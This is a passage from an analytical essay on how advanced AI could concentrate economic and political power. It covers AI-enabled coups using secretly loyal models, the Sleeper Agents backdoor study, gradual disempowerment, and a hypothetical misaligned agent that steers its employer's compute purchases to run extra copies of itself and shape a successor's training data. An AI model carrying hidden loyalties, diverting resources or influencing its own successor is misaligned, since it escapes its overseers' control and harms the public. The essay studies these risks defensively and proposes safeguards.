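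Copying is a much bigger problem for the argument, as Davidson accepts. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had invented. A company in the leading country would want to sell its AI to German factories, which have machines and skilled workers, and those factories would then build the new robots. To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. Leaks might become rarer if AIs did the research, since fewer people would know the secrets, but a rival could still buy a robot and take it apart.

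Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop them from copying it. He thinks an alliance might make that effort against authoritarian rivals, and the existing limits on chip exports are a start. Space could offer another route, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that got to the rest first might keep its lead permanently.

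Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world, but calls the possibility "strikingly plausible". Anthropic's revenue of $81 billion is less than a thousandth of world output. If it grew fivefold every year, it would take about four years to reach $50 trillion. Its growth slowed from much faster than that in the second quarter to slightly slower in the third, and no company has kept up such a pace at anything like that size. Its customers would also need trillions of dollars to pay it.

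### Using AI workers to seize power

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power illegally needs help from soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AIs did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a leader might need hardly anyone's cooperation.

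Davidson and colleagues think this could happen in several ways. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AIs that openly obey him rather than the law. An executive at an AI company could train its models to be secretly loyal to him, and governments might then use those models without knowing about the loyalty. AIs that help build later models could pass it on. The head of an AI project might also keep a much better model from everyone else, then set millions of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons.

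Some evidence suggests that a developer could hide a loyalty like this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to add security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But the researchers had trained it in deliberately and knew what to look for. A loyalty to one person would have to affect decisions in many unfamiliar situations, so it seems harder to build, and testers would have more chances to notice it.

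Earnings matter less here than in Karnofsky's argument. They pay for the chips, but money often can't buy loyalty, which the AIs would provide. A robot army loyal to one person or group wouldn't rebel as the East India Company's sepoys did, unless someone changed the robots' programming or the AIs had goals of their own.

Today's armed forces are made up of people, so a coup of this kind could not happen until militaries had handed a great deal of work to AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments use that time to train AIs to refuse to help with coups, have outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable systems.

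Company rules can also help to a limited extent. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company, owned by the seven co-founders, that holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects most of the board. This can stop the founders from controlling the board, but trustees and directors can't detect a hidden loyalty in a model by voting.

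### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Employers need staff, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Once AIs can fill these roles, people may have much less influence over how companies and governments behave, even if nobody plans it.

Suppose the owner of a bookkeeping firm replaces her staff with AI agents because they are cheaper. Later she lets the agents choose the firm's software and negotiate with its suppliers' agents. She could refuse at any point, but she would lose clients to firms that didn't. After ten years she still owns the firm and receives its profits, but she no longer understands its decisions well enough to overrule them.

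Something similar could happen to a government. The US federal government gets about four-fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes. If AIs did most of the work, much of that money would have to come from the companies that own them, and politicians would have more reason to keep those companies happy. Governments that rely on oil money rather than taxes often give their citizens less say. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

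Kulveit and colleagues also expect these changes to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and for media that make people more comfortable with it, which leads to laws that let AI do more.

Rudolf Laine made a related argument about wealth in *By Default, Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI* (2024). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can replace people in almost any job. Today a rich person can't easily buy talent, because brilliant people are hard to recognise and may prefer to work on something else. If AI is as talented as they are, people can buy as much talent as they can afford. Those who start with nothing would lose their main way of getting rich, and governments would have less reason to look after them.

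Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similar worries, although he is one of the people who would gain. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he noted that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of the US economy, which would be around $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had more than that. Amodei thought very powerful AI could bring AI companies, chipmakers and related businesses $3 trillion a year in revenue and produce personal fortunes in the trillions. He warned that democracy might stop working if the economy no longer needed ordinary people. OpenAI and Anthropic together now bring in revenue at an annual rate of about 4% of that $3 trillion.

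One objection is that the AIs' money still has human owners. If the AIs do what they are told, a shareholder who doesn't work can have as much influence as one who does. This objection is sound as long as people make the decisions and AIs obey them. It is little reassurance to people who own no shares, and it wouldn't help the bookkeeper, who can give any order she likes but no longer knows which orders would make things better.

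This could become a takeover without anyone breaking the law, as in Barnett's peaceful future. People might not learn that the change is irreversible until they try to reverse it.

### An AI that steers its employer's spending

An AI could also benefit from a company's money without owning it or diverting it to a hidden wallet. Suppose an AI developer uses agents to plan its compute purchases, and the model behind them is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend. The model could recommend a cloud supplier that monitors its customers poorly, or reserve more chips than a research project needs and run extra copies of itself on the rest.

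Agents could run thousands of copies of a human-level AI by steering a very small share of a company's spending. For example, 0.1% of Anthropic's quarterly compute bill is $9.9 million, which would rent about 1,800 H100s for the quarter at $2.50 per chip per hour. By Karnofsky's figure, those chips could run about 4,300 copies.

It is unclear whether anyone would notice. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly estimates that organisations lose about 5% of their revenue to fraud by their own staff. The figure is a guess based on its members' opinions, but it suggests that people hide much more than 0.1%. However, compute leaves better records than cash. Security alerts exposed ROME's mining, and an agent that ran thousands of copies for a quarter would have many more chances to set one off.

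The barriers that would stop an independent agent offer very little protection in this case. A bank that checks the customer's identity finds a real company with a tax number, and the company signs the contracts and owns the chips. Ohio's bill to stop AIs from owning property would make no difference, because the AI owns nothing. Nearly all the protection has to come from inside the company, through budgets, audits and people who ask what each cluster of chips is doing.

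Training would probably be the most valuable spending for an AI to steer. A developer pays billions of dollars to create its next model, and an agent that helped choose the training data might be able to make that model share its goals. The agent would then have a successor with the best hardware in the world, without diverting any money. Karnofsky expected this kind of interference from a patient AI.

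An AI like this might not need to steer anything for a long time. If it wants more copies of itself to exist, it can do good work, and its employer will buy more chips to run them. But the company could still retrain it or switch it off.

### Competition, tax, antitrust and public ownership

Competition is the best reason to doubt that one company will gain this much power. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan, and OpenAI has also been cutting prices aggressively. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. A company that tried to seize power would face rivals with their own models and many chips.

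That could change if one developer's AI became much better at improving itself than the others'. Competition also does nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment and may make it worse, because it pushes the bookkeeper to stop making her own decisions. It also pressures developers to spend less time checking their models.

Taxes could spread the money more widely, and Amodei supports progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular. A tax on profits would raise little now, because companies with operating losses have little profit to tax, and US law lets them deduct past losses from much of their later income. Governments could tax compute instead. A 1% tax on Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill would have raised $99 million, though the company would probably have passed some of it on to customers. A government that relied heavily on such taxes would also have the same problem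 as the oil states, because it would need AI companies more than it needs its citizens' work.

Antitrust law lets governments break up companies or restrict how they use a dominant position, but it moves slowly compared with AI. The US government sued Google over its search business in 2020 and won in 2024, but in 2025 the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue grew more than twelvefold in one year. A break-up would reduce what one executive could do with a secretly loyal model, but each of the new companies might still run a copy of it.

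Public ownership would give people income from AI even if they had no job. A 10% stake in Anthropic, at its current value of about $1.4 trillion, would be worth roughly $400 for every American. A 10% stake in all AI-related businesses, at the $30 trillion value Amodei imagined for them, would be worth nearly $9,000 for every American. Norway's oil fund similarly invests money for the public under rules set by parliament.

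A small government stake would leave the company's executives in control. Full nationalisation would transfer control from them to the head of a government that already has an army. Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state at least as much as company executives, so their proposals for outside checks and shared access would matter more for a government's AI than for a company's.
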